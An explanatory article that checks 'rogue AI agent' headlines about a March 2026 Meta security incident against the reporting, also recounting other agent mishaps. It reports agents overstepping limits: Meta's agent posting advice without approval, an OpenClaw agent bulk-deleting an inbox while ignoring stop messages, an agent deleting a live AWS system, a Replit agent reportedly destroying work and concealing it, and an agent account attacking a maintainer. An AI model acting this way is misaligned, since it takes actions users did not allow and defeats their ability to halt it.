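# The "rogue AI agent" headlines about Meta's March 2026 SEV1 incident, compared with the reported facts

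## AI agents at Meta and the word "rogue" before March 2026

In March 2026 an AI agent inside Meta posted technical advice on an internal forum without approval. An employee followed the advice, and for nearly two hours staff could access sensitive company and user data without authorization. One headline, in The Decoder, was *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta*. Readers could take "rogue" to mean that the software skipped a sign-off, did what someone had told it not to do, or worked against the people in charge of it.

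### Agents and approval steps

An AI agent is software built on a language model that can take actions as well as answer questions. The model writes a command, such as one to search a mailbox or post a reply, and a surrounding program runs it and adds the result to the model's input. The model then writes the next command, and the loop repeats until the task is finished or somebody stops it. Gizmodo described one such agent as giving a language model the ability to "reach" outside its chat box. A chatbot only returns text, so its wrong answer does harm only if somebody acts on it, but an agent with access to a mailbox can delete all the email in it.

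An approval step pauses that loop so the program can show a person the proposed action, which runs only if the person approves it. Developers can build this step into the program so that the action cannot run without approval. A user can also write "ask me first" in the instructions, but this works only if the model keeps following that instruction. The two look the same to the user as long as nothing goes wrong. Either way, the person approves only the action shown, so approving a forum post allows it to be published but doesn't guarantee that its advice is right.

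People also tire of approving each action. The security newsletter Resilient Cyber summarized research by Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, showing that users approved 93% of permission prompts. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval about 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. Writing for Anthropic in *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) described human review as the bottleneck once sessions run for hours or in parallel. In August, Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that on most paid plans an automated check now allows safe actions and blocks risky ones without asking the user each time. In some products, then, an agent that acts without human approval is working as designed, and whether the same behavior counts as a fault depends on the rule the operator had set.

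### OpenClaw and Meta's own agents

OpenClaw, an open-source program, made this kind of software popular. People run it on their own computers and instruct it through a messaging app such as WhatsApp, and it can also run tasks on a schedule. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) traced its history through its code repository. It began in November 2025 as Warelay, a relay for WhatsApp messages, and went through several more names (Clawdis, Clawdbot, Moltbot) before becoming OpenClaw on January 30, 2026. By mid-February it had 600 contributors and 196,000 stars on GitHub, the code-sharing site, and its creator, Peter Steinberger, was leaving for OpenAI. *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the first task advertised on OpenClaw's website is clearing the user's inbox.

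Businesses wanted OpenClaw's convenience but worried about its security. Ars Technica's *OpenClaw security fears lead Meta, other AI firms to restrict its use* (2026) reported in February that a Meta executive had told a team to keep OpenClaw off their regular work laptops. Vendors saw a market for safer agents. Axios' *Welcome to the AI agent arms race* (2026) described about a week in March in which Nvidia released a set of services meant to make OpenClaw more secure, Anthropic let users start office tasks from a phone, and Perplexity pitched its own agent as the safer alternative. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a conference that every company needed an "OpenClaw strategy".

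Meta's strategy included building its own AI agents. eWeek's *Mark Zuckerberg Is Building an AI Agent to Help Lead Meta* describes two internal tools. My Claw can use an employee's chat logs and work files, and can contact colleagues or their agents on the employee's behalf. Second Brain, which runs on Anthropic's Claude, indexes and searches project documents. Axios called the agent in the March incident an in-house tool similar to OpenClaw but did not name it.

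Employees had reason to use such tools heavily. Claire Zillman wrote in Heimer's *Fortune* newsletter *The message Mark Zuckerberg is sending with his AI sidekick* (2026) that Meta had become "borderline obsessed" with AI adoption across its staff. The company also reportedly ranks employees by how much AI they use. Within weeks, engineers learned that managers would look at their usage totals in performance reviews, according to Gergely Orosz, who writes the *Pragmatic Engineer* newsletter. An engineer who gave an agent a colleague's forum question in March was doing roughly what the company had been encouraging.

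### What a SEV is, and what the review is for

Meta rated the March incident SEV1. "SEV" is short for "site event", the company's term for an incident serious enough to need a formal response. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk*, a 2024 paper by Meta engineers (Abreu, Murali and colleagues), lists the criteria: a broken core function with no workaround, a run of critical customer reports about the same issue, and important problems with privacy, security, pricing or billing. A data exposure can therefore qualify even if every product keeps running.

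Meta's SEV scale has changed. *Large Scale Studies of Memory, Storage, and Network Failures* (2019) describes Facebook's older system, which had three levels. SEV3 was the lowest and covered failures of internal tools and faults that customers barely noticed. SEV1 was the highest and covered events such as the loss of a data center or an entire product. In 2026, according to The Decoder, SEV1 was the second-highest level, so readers who apply the old scale to the March incident will mistake it for one of the most severe kind. Both versions of the scale grade an incident by its consequences, and an AI agent's involvement does not raise the level.

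Meta's engineers have described the review that follows an incident response in consistent terms for over a decade. In *Fail at Scale* (2015), Ben Maurer wrote that the purpose was "not to assign blame" and that nobody had lost a job because an incident came under review. Reviewers asked how staff had detected the problem, whether the right people had become involved quickly, what fixed it, and what would stop it from happening again. A former Instagram engineer who had handled more than 50 SEVs described a similar process in hamy.xyz's *How Meta runs blameless Post-mortems at scale* (2024). The staff involved open an entry in a dedicated tool and record the root cause, impact and timeline. The most serious cases go to a recurring meeting, where specialists from other teams search the timeline for the slow or weak point. In a talk listed by @Scale, the company's conference series, Meta engineers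 argued that having more SEVs makes them more reliable. According to Orosz, the process was still running in June 2026.

Lopreiato, Iyengar and colleagues (2026), in *(Almost) Fail & Tell*, describe a faulty update to a scheduler, the program that starts and stops jobs in a data center. The scheduler began stopping jobs that should have kept running, including a storage service that it needed itself. The scheduler then went down too, and engineers could no longer reverse the update in the normal way. They moved user traffic to other data centers, restarted the scheduler with a recovery tool, removed the circular dependency and made recovery drills mandatory. The paper describes the failure in technical terms, as a software bug and a "dependency inversion".

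### Summer Yue's inbox

Meta was already associated with the word "rogue" before the forum incident because of a different agent, OpenClaw. Summer Yue is director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, where alignment means getting AI systems to do what people intend. Yue had tested OpenClaw on a small test inbox, where it worked well, and then used it on a real one. Yue told it to suggest what to archive or delete, and "don't action until I tell you to".

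On February 23, 2026, Yue posted the result on X, and Willison reproduced the posts. The screenshots show the agent running commands to trash mail in bulk. One command carried the comment "Nuclear option: trash EVERYTHING in inbox older than Feb 15", with an exception for a list of messages to keep. At 6:00 p.m. Yue asked what was going on, then wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, but the agent kept running commands. Yue could not halt it from a phone and ran to the Mac mini to stop it. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes the agent's later apology, which included a promise that it would not happen again.

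Yue blamed context compaction. A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a conversation nears that limit, OpenClaw replaces the older messages with a summary and keeps the recent ones whole, according to its *Compaction* page. The test inbox fit in the context window, but the real one did not, and Yue's first instruction was among the oldest text in the conversation. If a summary leaves out "wait until I tell you", the model continues without that instruction, so an approval step that exists only in the prompt can be lost.

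Compaction explains less well why the three stop messages failed, because they were the newest text in the exchange, which OpenClaw keeps. The agent may have been partway through a batch of commands and not yet received the messages, but this is a guess.

The evidence for all this comes from Yue, who called it a "Rookie mistake tbh" in a comment quoted by VentureBeat. VentureBeat noted that it could not independently verify the incident, and accounts of the damage vary. The AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* page describes the agent as "reportedly" trying to delete emails. The OECD incident monitor's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) puts the loss at hundreds of messages, in a summary labeled "AI generated". On the main stage of Mobile World Congress in Barcelona, the researcher Kate Crawford said that the agent had deleted the entire inbox. By March 5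 the post had close to 10 million views, according to Ahmed, and the word "rogue" had become established in headlines such as The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. When a second story about Meta and an agent broke in March, The Decoder and VentureBeat both recounted Yue's alongside it, although the software and the harm were different.

### Three senses of "rogue"

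In its weakest sense, a rogue agent is one that acts without the approval it needed. The March forum post is an example, since Meta confirmed to Axios that the agent posted without an employee's approval. Such an agent needs no purpose of its own, and a badly set permission would be enough. Axios stretched "go rogue" to cover an outage at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business. According to the Financial Times, a human had misconfigured an agent's permissions, and the agent deleted and rebuilt a live system, causing 13 hours of disruption.

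In a stronger sense, "rogue" means that an agent defied an explicit instruction. The obvious example is Yue's inbox, where the agent did not obey messages telling it to stop. Those messages are better evidence of defiance than the earlier instruction, because it is doubtful that an agent can defy an instruction that has dropped out of the model's input.

In the strongest sense of "rogue", an agent pursues a goal against its operators' control. Such cases are harder to establish, because outsiders seldom know what the operator wanted. In February 2026 Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the charting library matplotlib, rejected a code contribution from an account that appeared to be running on OpenClaw. The account then published a blog post accusing Shambaugh of prejudice. Shambaugh took the post as an AI's attempt to bully its way into the project. Willison thought an OpenClaw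 agent might well do this unprompted, but pointed out that a person could just as easily have told it to, in which case it was following instructions.

OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of software security risks, defined "Rogue Agents" in December 2025 as the tenth entry in its list for AI agents. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, summarize the entry as "misalignment, concealment, and self-directed action". Their example is a coding agent from the company Replit that reportedly destroyed a customer's work in 2025 and then tried to hide it. Snyk's *Rogue agents*, a training course on the same risk, describes "malicious or compromised" agents that depart from their intended function or authorized scope. An unapproved forum post would meet the "authorized scope" criterion alone, but the words "malicious or compromised" and OWASP's mention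 of concealment bring the definitions closer to the strongest sense of "rogue". The OWASP list also has separate entries for agents that misuse legitimate tools and for confident explanations that lead people to approve harmful actions, so its users can describe failures by agents that aren't hostile without calling them rogue.

Bengio and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report 2026* reserves "loss of control", the phrase AI safety researchers use, for scenarios in which AI systems "operate outside of anyone's control" and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. This definition adds a condition about recovery to the strongest sense of "rogue". Yue's case did not meet that condition, because Yue regained control by reaching a computer. The report judged in February 2026 that AI systems were not yet capable of causing loss of control.

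Other definitions of loss of control are broader. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), describes it as humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". A few minutes in which stop messages have no effect come closer to that, although the code includes deception and power-seeking among the causes. An AI policy practitioner interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026) called the term "poorly defined to date". The paper itself treats loss of control as a matter of degree, and a chatbot that gets around one of its guardrails technically counts at the low end.

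## What reportedly happened at Meta in March 2026

Almost everything public about the forum incident comes from one news article and one company spokesperson. The Information first reported the incident on March 18, 2026, in an article by Jyoti Mann, who had seen internal Meta communications and Meta's own incident report. Meta confirmed that the incident had happened. The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026) then added longer statements from Tracy Clayton, a Meta spokesperson. The incident report does not appear to be public.

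Most of Mann's article is behind a paywall. The free opening covers the question, the agent's post, the missing approval and employees' access to data they had no authorization to see, but it ends before anyone follows the advice. Most readers depend for the rest on outlets that drew on the full article, including The Decoder, Engadget's *A Meta agentic AI sparked a security incident by acting without permission*, Privacy Guides' *Severe Meta Cybersecurity Incident Caused by AI Agent* and ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*. Where these four summaries agree, readers can be fairly sure what Mann wrote, but they have no independent check on it because all four rely on his article.

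### The date

No outlet has given the exact day. Mann wrote on Wednesday, March 18, that the episode "occurred last week", which puts it in the week that began on Monday, March 9. The Verge also wrote "last week", and its article points to the same week. It was out by the afternoon of Thursday, March 19, when readers were already commenting on a Slashdot post that quotes it, *Rogue AI Triggers Serious Security Incident At Meta* (2026). Even if "last week" meant roughly seven days before Mann's article, that would be March 11, which is in the same week. *AI incident at Meta drives improvements in the security and control of autonomous systems* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, gives the date as "mid-March", which is consistent with that week.

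Several records nevertheless date the incident to March 18. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1471* (2026) does so, although the only article attached to the entry opens with "For almost two hours last week". OECD's *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident* (2026), an entry in the organization's incident monitor, gives the same date. VentureBeat dates Meta's confirmation to March 18 but also refers to "the March 18 Meta exposure". These sources most likely used the date of the news as the date of the incident. The week of March 9 is the better date for comparing the incident with other events at Meta.

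### From the question to the post

The incident began when a Meta employee posted a technical question on an internal discussion forum. Mann reported this from the internal documents. Clayton implied the same in statements to The Verge, describing the agent as responding to a question on a thread. Nobody has reported what the question was about.

A software engineer then gave the question to an in-house agent tool to analyze, according to Mann's documents. Clayton's description of the tool supports this account. Mann had likened it to OpenClaw, and Clayton called it "similar in nature to OpenClaw within a secure development environment". The engineer was therefore using Meta's own software, not OpenClaw itself.

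Clayton did not explain what "secure" meant. A Slashdot reader asked how the environment could be secure if an agent inside it could reply on a forum. Meta may have cut the environment off from the internet or from live systems but still let the agent access the company forum, though this is a guess.

Some retellings omit the engineer's request. Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, described the agent as detecting the question on its own. In Mann's account, the engineer started the agent and chose its task, so the agent departed from the engineer's wishes only at the next step.

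After the analysis, the agent posted its answer on the forum as a reply to the original question. Mann, drawing on internal communications, wrote that it did so "without approval from the employee", meaning the engineer who was using it. The Verge also reported that the agent replied without getting approval first. In the quoted statements, Clayton confirmed that the agent responded to the question but did not mention approval. The Verge wrote that the agent replied "publicly", but the forum was internal, so the audience was other Meta employees.

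The Verge also reported that only the person who requested the reply was meant to see it. According to Techzine's *AI agent error leads to data breach at Meta*, the engineer wanted help formulating a response, and the agent should first have provided a draft. That detail is third-hand, because Techzine relied on another outlet's summary of The Information's reporting.

One Slashdot reader doubted that the agent had posted without anyone telling it to. Another said they had asked a chatbot to propose a code change in their own copy of a project, but it sent the proposal to the public project instead. The anecdote is anonymous and proves nothing about Meta, but it illustrates how an agent can put unfinished work in front of other people during an ordinary task.

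### The advice and the employee who followed it

The agent's answer was wrong. In the free part of the article, Mann wrote only that the agent offered advice on the technical issue. The Verge reported that the advice "provided inaccurate information", quoting the words without naming the speaker. They probably came from Meta, because The Verge also paraphrased Clayton as saying that the agent had posted inaccurate technical advice. Going by that paraphrase, Meta has accepted this part of the account too.

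"Inaccurate" could mean that the agent misdescribed what a command does, or that it proposed a change that solved the original problem but also opened data to more people. *Meta AI agent exposes sensitive data in internal leak* (Knowles, 2026) quotes a version of the second explanation from Gidi Cohen, chief executive of the security firm Bonfy.AI, who said the agent produced a "reasonable" plan that quietly exposed a huge amount of data. Cohen's firm sells controls against this kind of leak, and nothing in the article suggests that Cohen had inside knowledge of the case, so the description is best read as an informed guess.

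Somebody at Meta then did what the answer recommended. Engadget, Privacy Guides, ITPro and Techzine identified that person as the employee who had asked the question. The Verge wrote only "an employee", and Clayton referred to "the engineer that acted on that". Landymore, in *Rogue AI Agent Triggers Emergency at Meta*, wrote "another employee", which could mean a third person or just someone other than the engineer who had used the agent.

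Of these outlets, only Information Age clearly suggests that a third person was involved. It reports that one employee posted the question and another read the agent's answer and followed it. But it also reports that the agent needed approval from the employee who posted the question. This treats that employee and the engineer as the same person, so the account is a poor guide to who did what.

The employee who asked the question was probably the one who followed the agent's advice. The outlets that say so attribute their accounts to Mann's article, either directly or through another report, and that employee had the most obvious reason to try the answer. If they are right, the engineer ran the agent, and the employee set off the exposure by following its advice. No published account says the engineer touched the affected systems, and none names either person.

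### The access that opened

Mann reported that the employee's action gave staff access to sensitive company and user data they were not authorized to see. Knowles wrote that Meta had confirmed this.

No account describes what happened between the employee's action and the exposure. Engadget wrote of a "domino effect" and The Decoder of a chain reaction. Both phrases suggest that one change led to others, rather than that the employee simply gave colleagues access to a set of files.

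The accounts are also vague about scale. Mann wrote that the data was open to "Meta employees", while Engadget reported that "some engineers" gained access to systems. Privacy Guides described the material as internal data about employees and users. ITPro referred to "huge amounts" of company data and Landymore to "troves", but nobody has published a figure, and these descriptions of size may all come from the same passage in Mann's article.

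Meta rated the incident SEV1. The Decoder and Privacy Guides took the rating from Mann, and The Verge also reported it. Information Age wrongly described SEV1 as the highest level, which it was only on Facebook's older scale. Nobody has reported whether Meta assigned the level while the data was still exposed or afterwards. Mann wrote that the agent's action "triggered a major security alert", so staff probably raised the alarm at the time.

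The exposure lasted almost two hours, according to The Verge, The Decoder and Privacy Guides. Engadget rounded this to two hours, and ITPro wrote "over two hours". The outlets also disagree about what this period covers. Information Age wrote that the incident lasted nearly two hours "before being discovered". INCIBE wrote that about two hours passed before security teams detected and contained it.

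If Meta's staff took two hours to notice the problem, the data was open for longer than that, because they still had to close the access. If the two hours run from the first unauthorized access to the repair, staff may have noticed within minutes. The second reading better fits The Verge, which describes almost two hours in which employees had unauthorized access, and Engadget, which refers to the two hours when the breach was active. No account explains how staff noticed.

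The Verge reported that the issue "has since been resolved", and Knowles reported that Meta said it had contained the problem. Reports of what Meta changed afterwards are less well supported. INCIBE wrote that the company had strengthened its controls on AI agents, but it cited no Meta statement for this and presented several of the measures as "possible". Techzine wrote that Meta had emphasized the need for further measures. Clayton's published statements don't mention stronger controls or a need for further measures.

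### Clayton's defense and The Verge's objections

Clayton told The Verge that the agent "took no action aside from providing a response to a question". By this account, a person made the change that exposed the data. In The Verge's paraphrase, Clayton added that a human could have posted the same bad advice.

Taken literally, "no action aside from providing a response" plays down the agent's forum post, which was an action and, according to Mann and The Verge, lacked approval. The Verge's paraphrase, that the agent took no *technical* action beyond the post, is more exact.

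Clayton, the spokesperson, also said that the employee was "fully aware that they were communicating with an automated bot", citing a disclaimer in the footer and the employee's own reply on the thread. The Decoder independently reported that the post was labeled as AI-generated, so the claim about the disclaimer is fairly well supported.

Clayton probably meant the employee who had asked the question, read the agent's answer and replied to it. The full phrase, "the employee interacting with the system", would normally describe the engineer who was using the agent, but that engineer already knew the agent was a bot and would hardly have needed a footer to find out. Meta has not published the reply, so it is unclear whether the employee wrote it before following the advice or after something had gone wrong. The reply would show that the employee knowingly relied on a bot only if it was written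 before the employee followed the advice.

Even a clear label shows only that software wrote the answer, not whether a colleague checked it before it was posted. An employee who knew that a fellow engineer was using the agent might have assumed that the engineer had looked at the answer first. There is no evidence either way about what the employee in this incident assumed.

Finally, Clayton, the spokesperson, said the incident would not have happened had the engineer who acted on the answer "known better, or did other checks". This is hard to dispute, because a check that caught the mistake would have prevented the exposure. But it leaves out an earlier chance to catch the mistake, when the engineer who used the agent could have read the answer before anyone else did. Landymore took the statement as an attempt to shift the blame to human error.

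The Verge accepted that a human could have given the same advice, but pointed out that a human might have tested it further and made a more complete judgment before sharing it. Clayton's comparison is fair about the content of the advice, since colleagues also give each other wrong answers. But a colleague can try a command first or admit to being unsure, and nobody has reported whether the agent tested anything or expressed any doubt. The Verge was right to say only that a human "might" have done more, because plenty of people answer forum questions from memory.

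The other objection was that nobody outside Meta knows whether the engineer who used the agent planned to post the answer. How much the missing approval mattered depends on that. If the engineer wanted the analysis only as private notes, the employee who asked would never have seen the advice without the unapproved post, and the exposure would not have happened. If the engineer intended to pass the answer on unread, the same thread would have appeared a few minutes later, with approval. The engineer might also have read the draft, noticed the error and corrected it.

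### What "no user data was mishandled" covers

Meta told both The Information and The Verge that "no user data was mishandled". Meta did not claim that no user data was exposed, and Mann reported that the data unauthorized employees could reach included user data.

Data is exposed as soon as people without authorization can open it, whether or not anyone does. The Meta spokesperson's denial that user data was mishandled most naturally means that nobody copied, shared or used it. It may or may not also mean that nobody looked at it. Meta evidently uses "mishandled" narrowly, since its spokesperson confirmed the incident while denying mishandling, though one could argue that leaving user data open to the wrong staff for two hours is itself mishandling.

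Meta's assurance is also limited to user data, although Mann reported that sensitive company data was accessible too.

Some outlets reported a broader assurance that there was no evidence of anyone exploiting the access or making data public, but they differ on who gave it. Engadget attributed it to an unnamed source. The Decoder placed it directly after the spokesperson's statement, as though Meta had said it, and Techzine attributed a similar claim about misuse to the company. The difference matters because an unnamed source's assurance doesn't commit Meta the way an on-the-record statement would.

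The "no evidence" statement, whoever made it, depends on how thoroughly Meta searched. Systems that hold sensitive data often keep access logs, which record who opened what and when. The assurance is strong if Meta's staff checked complete logs for those two hours and found nothing unusual, but weak if the logs were incomplete or nobody had examined them yet. None of the accounts mentions logs. Engadget suggested that the absence of harm might be "dumb luck more than anything else".

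Knowles also reported Meta's assurance that the data had not leaked outside the company. That assurance does not cover what employees did with the data while they could open it. The SEV1 rating is compatible with all of these statements, since a company can treat an exposure as serious even if nobody took advantage of it.

### What is not public

When VentureBeat covered the incident in March, it noted that nobody had publicly explained the exposure "at a forensic level". That is still a fair description of the published accounts. The main gaps are these:

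- The text of the thread. Nobody has published the question, the agent's advice or the employee's reply. Without them, outsiders cannot judge whether a competent engineer should have spotted the mistake, which is what Clayton's "known better" implies.
- The missing approval. Meta has not explained whether the tool had a built-in approval step that failed, whether the engineer had written an instruction that the agent did not follow, or whether the tool had permission to post and the engineer did not expect it to. VentureBeat wrote that the agent held valid credentials and passed every identity check. This is plausible, since the post went through, but VentureBeat cited no Meta document for it.
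- The setting that the employee changed. The accounts describe the employee as acting on the advice and go no further. The action could have been a change to permissions, an edit to a configuration file or a command that moved data somewhere more widely accessible.
- The systems and the data. "Sensitive company and user data" is about as specific as the reporting gets. For a later internal exposure, involving a program that tracked employees' laptops, WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program* could be much more precise, because WIRED had seen documents that listed private conversations and performance data among the contents. No comparable list exists for March.
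- The number of people who gained access. "Some engineers" could mean one team or a large part of the engineering staff. The number who actually opened anything is a separate figure, and Meta has published neither.
- The access logs, or any account of what Meta found in them.

Finally, issues other than the advice contributed to the incident. Engadget reported that Meta's internal report pointed to additional issues that led to the breach. Privacy Guides cited an employee who spoke to The Information, and wrote that other security issues had contributed to the incident's *severity*. In Engadget's version, the bad advice was one of several causes, and the data might have stayed closed without the other issues. The advice could have been enough to expose the data in the Privacy Guides version, with the other issues making the result worse. Both outlets were paraphrasing the same paywalled article,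 and neither identified the issues.

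## How the March headlines described the incident

The first report, Mann's article in The Information, was headlined *Inside Meta, a Rogue AI Agent Triggers Security Alert* and began with the words "A rogue AI agent". No other outlet appears to have read Meta's incident report, so writers who followed Mann had some reason to think the word "rogue" came from Meta.

### Where the label came from

Mann's first sentence explains the label "rogue", saying that the agent triggered the alert "by taking action without approval". That is the weakest sense of the word, and nothing in the free part of the article suggests that Mann meant anything stronger. Mann uses "rogue" without quotation marks or attribution. The article first cites the incident report two paragraphs later, as a source for the sequence of events, and that paragraph calls the software just "the AI agent".

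It is unknown whether the incident report used the word "rogue". Mann or an editor may have taken it from the report, from Meta's internal messages, or from the coverage of Yue's inbox, which had already made the term familiar. Meta engineers describe failures in dry technical terms in their published papers, which makes the word slightly less likely in a formal report, but an internal report doesn't have to read like a paper. Clayton did not use the word in the statements that The Verge published.

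Some retellings attribute the word "rogue" to Meta. Sumsub's *Rogue AI Agent at Meta Triggers Security Incident After Exposing Sensitive Data* (2026) says an internal Meta report "reveals that a rogue AI agent" set off the incident. BitcoinWorld's *Rogue AI Agent Sparks Critical Security Crisis at Meta, Exposing Sensitive Data* (2026) cites the internal report for its opening sentence about "a rogue AI agent". SentiSense's automated market summary, *Meta Experiences Large Sensitive Data Leak Due to AI Agent Error*, says Meta classified "a rogue AI agent incident" as SEV1. Meta did give the incident that rating, but there is no evidence that it called the agent rogue when it did so. Malik's *Meta’s “Rogue AI Agent” Incident Exposes Internal Data Risks for Two Hours* (2026) is more careful and puts the phrase in quotation marks, although it also credits TechCrunch with breaking the story.

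Mann's first sentence also leaves out the employee who followed the advice. Mann wrote that the agent's action "led to the exposure" of the data. That is accurate, since "led to" allows for a step in between, but a reader who stopped at the paywall would not have known there was one. VentureBeat opened with nearly the same sentence, but wrote that the agent "took action without approval and exposed" the data, which makes it seem that the agent opened the data itself.

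### Sixteen headlines

The March headlines usually left out the employee. The table below compares sixteen of them. Most come from American outlets, but The Decoder is German, ITPro is British and Techzine is Dutch. NDTV's *Rogue AI Agent At Meta Exposes Sensitive Data* and Analytics Insight's *Rogue Meta AI Agent Leaks Sensitive Data in Two-Hour Scare* come from India. Gadget Review's *Meta’s AI Agent Triggers Security Breach in Hours-Long Incident* is one of the American headlines. *Meta's rogue AI agent passed every identity check* (Columbus, 2026) appeared in VentureBeat, and eWeek's *This Week in AI* (Harvey, 2026) covered the incident as one of five stories.

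The last column lists the cause of the exposure or incident, according to each headline's grammar. A dash in the date column means the exact day is uncertain.

| Outlet | Date in March | Headline | "Rogue"? | Human action? | Grammatical cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Information | 18 | Inside Meta, a Rogue AI Agent Triggers Security Alert | Yes | No | The agent |
| Engadget | 18 | A Meta agentic AI sparked a security incident by acting without permission | No | No | The agent, by acting without permission |
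| The Verge | by 19 | A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta | Yes | No | The AI |
| The Decoder | by 19 | A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta | Yes | No | The agent |
| Slashdot | 19 | Rogue AI Triggers Serious Security Incident At Meta | Yes | No | The AI |
| VentureBeat (Columbus) | 19 | Meta's rogue AI agent passed every identity check (first part) | Yes | No | None given |
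| eWeek (Harvey) | 19 | This Week in AI: Meta Incident Highlights a Loss of Control | No | No | None given |
| Sumsub | 20 | Rogue AI Agent at Meta Triggers Security Incident After Exposing Sensitive Data | Yes | No | The agent |
| Gadget Review | by 20 | Meta's AI Agent Triggers Security Breach in Hours-Long Incident | No | No | The agent |
| Futurism (Landymore) | by 21 | Rogue AI Agent Triggers Emergency at Meta | Yes | No | The agent |
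| NDTV | by 22 | Rogue AI Agent At Meta Exposes Sensitive Data, Triggers 2nd-Highest Security Severity Alert | Yes | No | The agent |
| Privacy Guides | 22 | Severe Meta Cybersecurity Incident Caused by AI Agent | No | No | The agent |
| SecurityBrief Asia (Knowles) | 25 | Meta AI agent exposes sensitive data in internal leak | No | No | The agent |
| ITPro | – | Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent, ended up exposing user data | No | Yes | The engineer |
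| Techzine | – | AI agent error leads to data breach at Meta | No | No | The agent's error |
| Analytics Insight | – | Rogue Meta AI Agent Leaks Sensitive Data in Two-Hour Scare | Yes | No | The agent |

Nine of the sixteen headlines contain the word "rogue". Thirteen give the AI or its error as the cause. ITPro's gives the engineer as the cause and is the only one that mentions anything a person did. The VentureBeat and eWeek headlines give no cause.

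The sample includes only English headlines and favors sites that are easy to find, so nine in sixteen is not an estimate of how common the word was in coverage worldwide. The headlines are also not all independent, since Slashdot's is a light edit of The Verge's.

There is little evidence from other languages. BestHub's *Meta’s Rogue AI Agent Triggers Two‑Hour Security Crisis* appears to be a translation from Chinese. Its full title ends with "OpenClaw's Dark Turn", although Meta did not build OpenClaw and the agent was a different program. A German vendor newsletter, kiteworksgerman, cites Meta's two hours of exposure to show that AI agents can be an insider threat, a category that companies normally apply to their own staff. The Spanish, French, Portuguese, Japanese and Hindi press may have used different words.

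The choice of verb also affects how accurately a headline describes the incident. Most of the headlines say the agent "triggers", "sparked", "caused" or "led to" an incident, alert or emergency. These verbs are loose but defensible, because the incident followed from the agent's unapproved post. "Exposes" and "leaks", used by NDTV, Sumsub, Analytics Insight and SecurityBrief Asia, are harder to defend because they suggest that the agent opened the data directly. SecurityBrief Asia's headline is less accurate on this point than The Verge's, even though it avoids the word "rogue" and The Verge's uses it.

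Two headlines described what happened instead of using the word "rogue". Engadget, publishing on the same day as The Information, wrote that the agent had sparked the incident "by acting without permission". This is how Mann explained "rogue", and readers can't mistake it for anything worse. In ITPro's headline, an engineer "trusted advice from an AI agent" and exposed user data. That describes the last step correctly but omits the agent's unapproved post, so it resembles Meta's defense of the agent.

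None of the sixteen headlines mentions both the unapproved post and the employee who acted on it. A headline the same length as ITPro's, thirteen words, could have included both, such as "Meta employee exposed data after following advice an AI agent posted without approval". gentic.news' *Meta's Internal AI Agent Triggered Sev 1 Security Incident* (2026), which is not in the table, did about as well as Engadget because its full headline ends with "by Posting Unauthorized Advice". The site labels the article AI-generated.

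### The articles under the headlines

The articles were often more careful than their headlines. The Verge's text never calls the forum agent rogue outright. It says the exposure resulted from inaccurate advice and reports Clayton's point that the agent took no technical action itself. The text uses the word only in its last paragraph, which says the OpenClaw agent that deleted Yue's email "went more directly rogue". "More directly" suggests that The Verge thought the label fitted the forum agent only loosely. The same paragraph attributes both cases to ordinary weaknesses of AI models, which sometimes misread instructions and give wrong answers.

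Slashdot did not make that distinction when it introduced The Verge's story. It wrote in its first line that an agent "went rogue at Meta" for the second time in a month, "this time giving an engineer incorrect advice". This treats giving incorrect advice as going rogue, and by that standard every chatbot error would count.

NDTV used "rogue" in yet another sense. Its article says that "apart from acting rogue", the agent also gave incorrect advice, so the word covers only the unapproved post. The headline says the agent exposed the data, and the first paragraph corrects this by saying that the post "led to an employee inadvertently exposing" it. But the step-by-step account that follows leaves out the employee and says the advice itself made the data available.

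NDTV also wrote "public forum" twice, in an AI-generated summary at the top and in the text, although it elsewhere called the forum internal. A reader could easily conclude that the agent had posted on the open internet. Under the subheading "AI Gone Rogue", the article then discusses Yue's inbox and a paper in Science, which warned that coordinated AI agents could spread false stories on social media and undermine democracy. The subheading covers both that threat and one wrong answer on a company forum, which have little in common.

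At Futurism, Landymore repeated "rogue AI agent" in the first sentence and then blamed "a mix of AI hallucination and a game of telephone". Nobody outside Meta knows whether the advice contained a hallucination, which is a false statement that a model presents as fact. The telephone comparison doesn't quite fit either, because players in that game garble a message as they pass it along, and the agent's answer was apparently wrong from the beginning. Still, Landymore was describing a mishap, and the article contrasts Meta with rivals such as Amazon, where AI agents had made "catastrophic technical changes". Landymore also wondered whether Meta had more reason to play the incident down, out of embarrassment, or to play it up as a sign of what its AI could do.

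Engadget's headline is restrained and its first sentence mentions the employee, but its last paragraph calls this the latest incident in which "human employees have lost control over an AI agent". According to the published accounts, the agent only posted one answer, and nobody has reported that anyone at Meta tried and failed to stop it. Engadget's other examples include a flaw at Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that Meta had recently bought. Engadget attributes that flaw to an oversight in how the site was built, so it is a poor example of losing control of an agent.

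### Changes to the facts

Some accounts misstated the events themselves. On March 19, Harvey wrote that a Meta agent "went rogue" and posted "unauthorized analysis of company and user data" on an internal forum. In The Information's account, the agent analyzed a technical question, and the company and user data became accessible only afterwards. Harvey seems to have conflated the analysis with the exposure. That is an easy mistake to make from the free paragraphs of Mann's article, which mention the analysis, the post and the exposure but not the employee whose involvement connects them.

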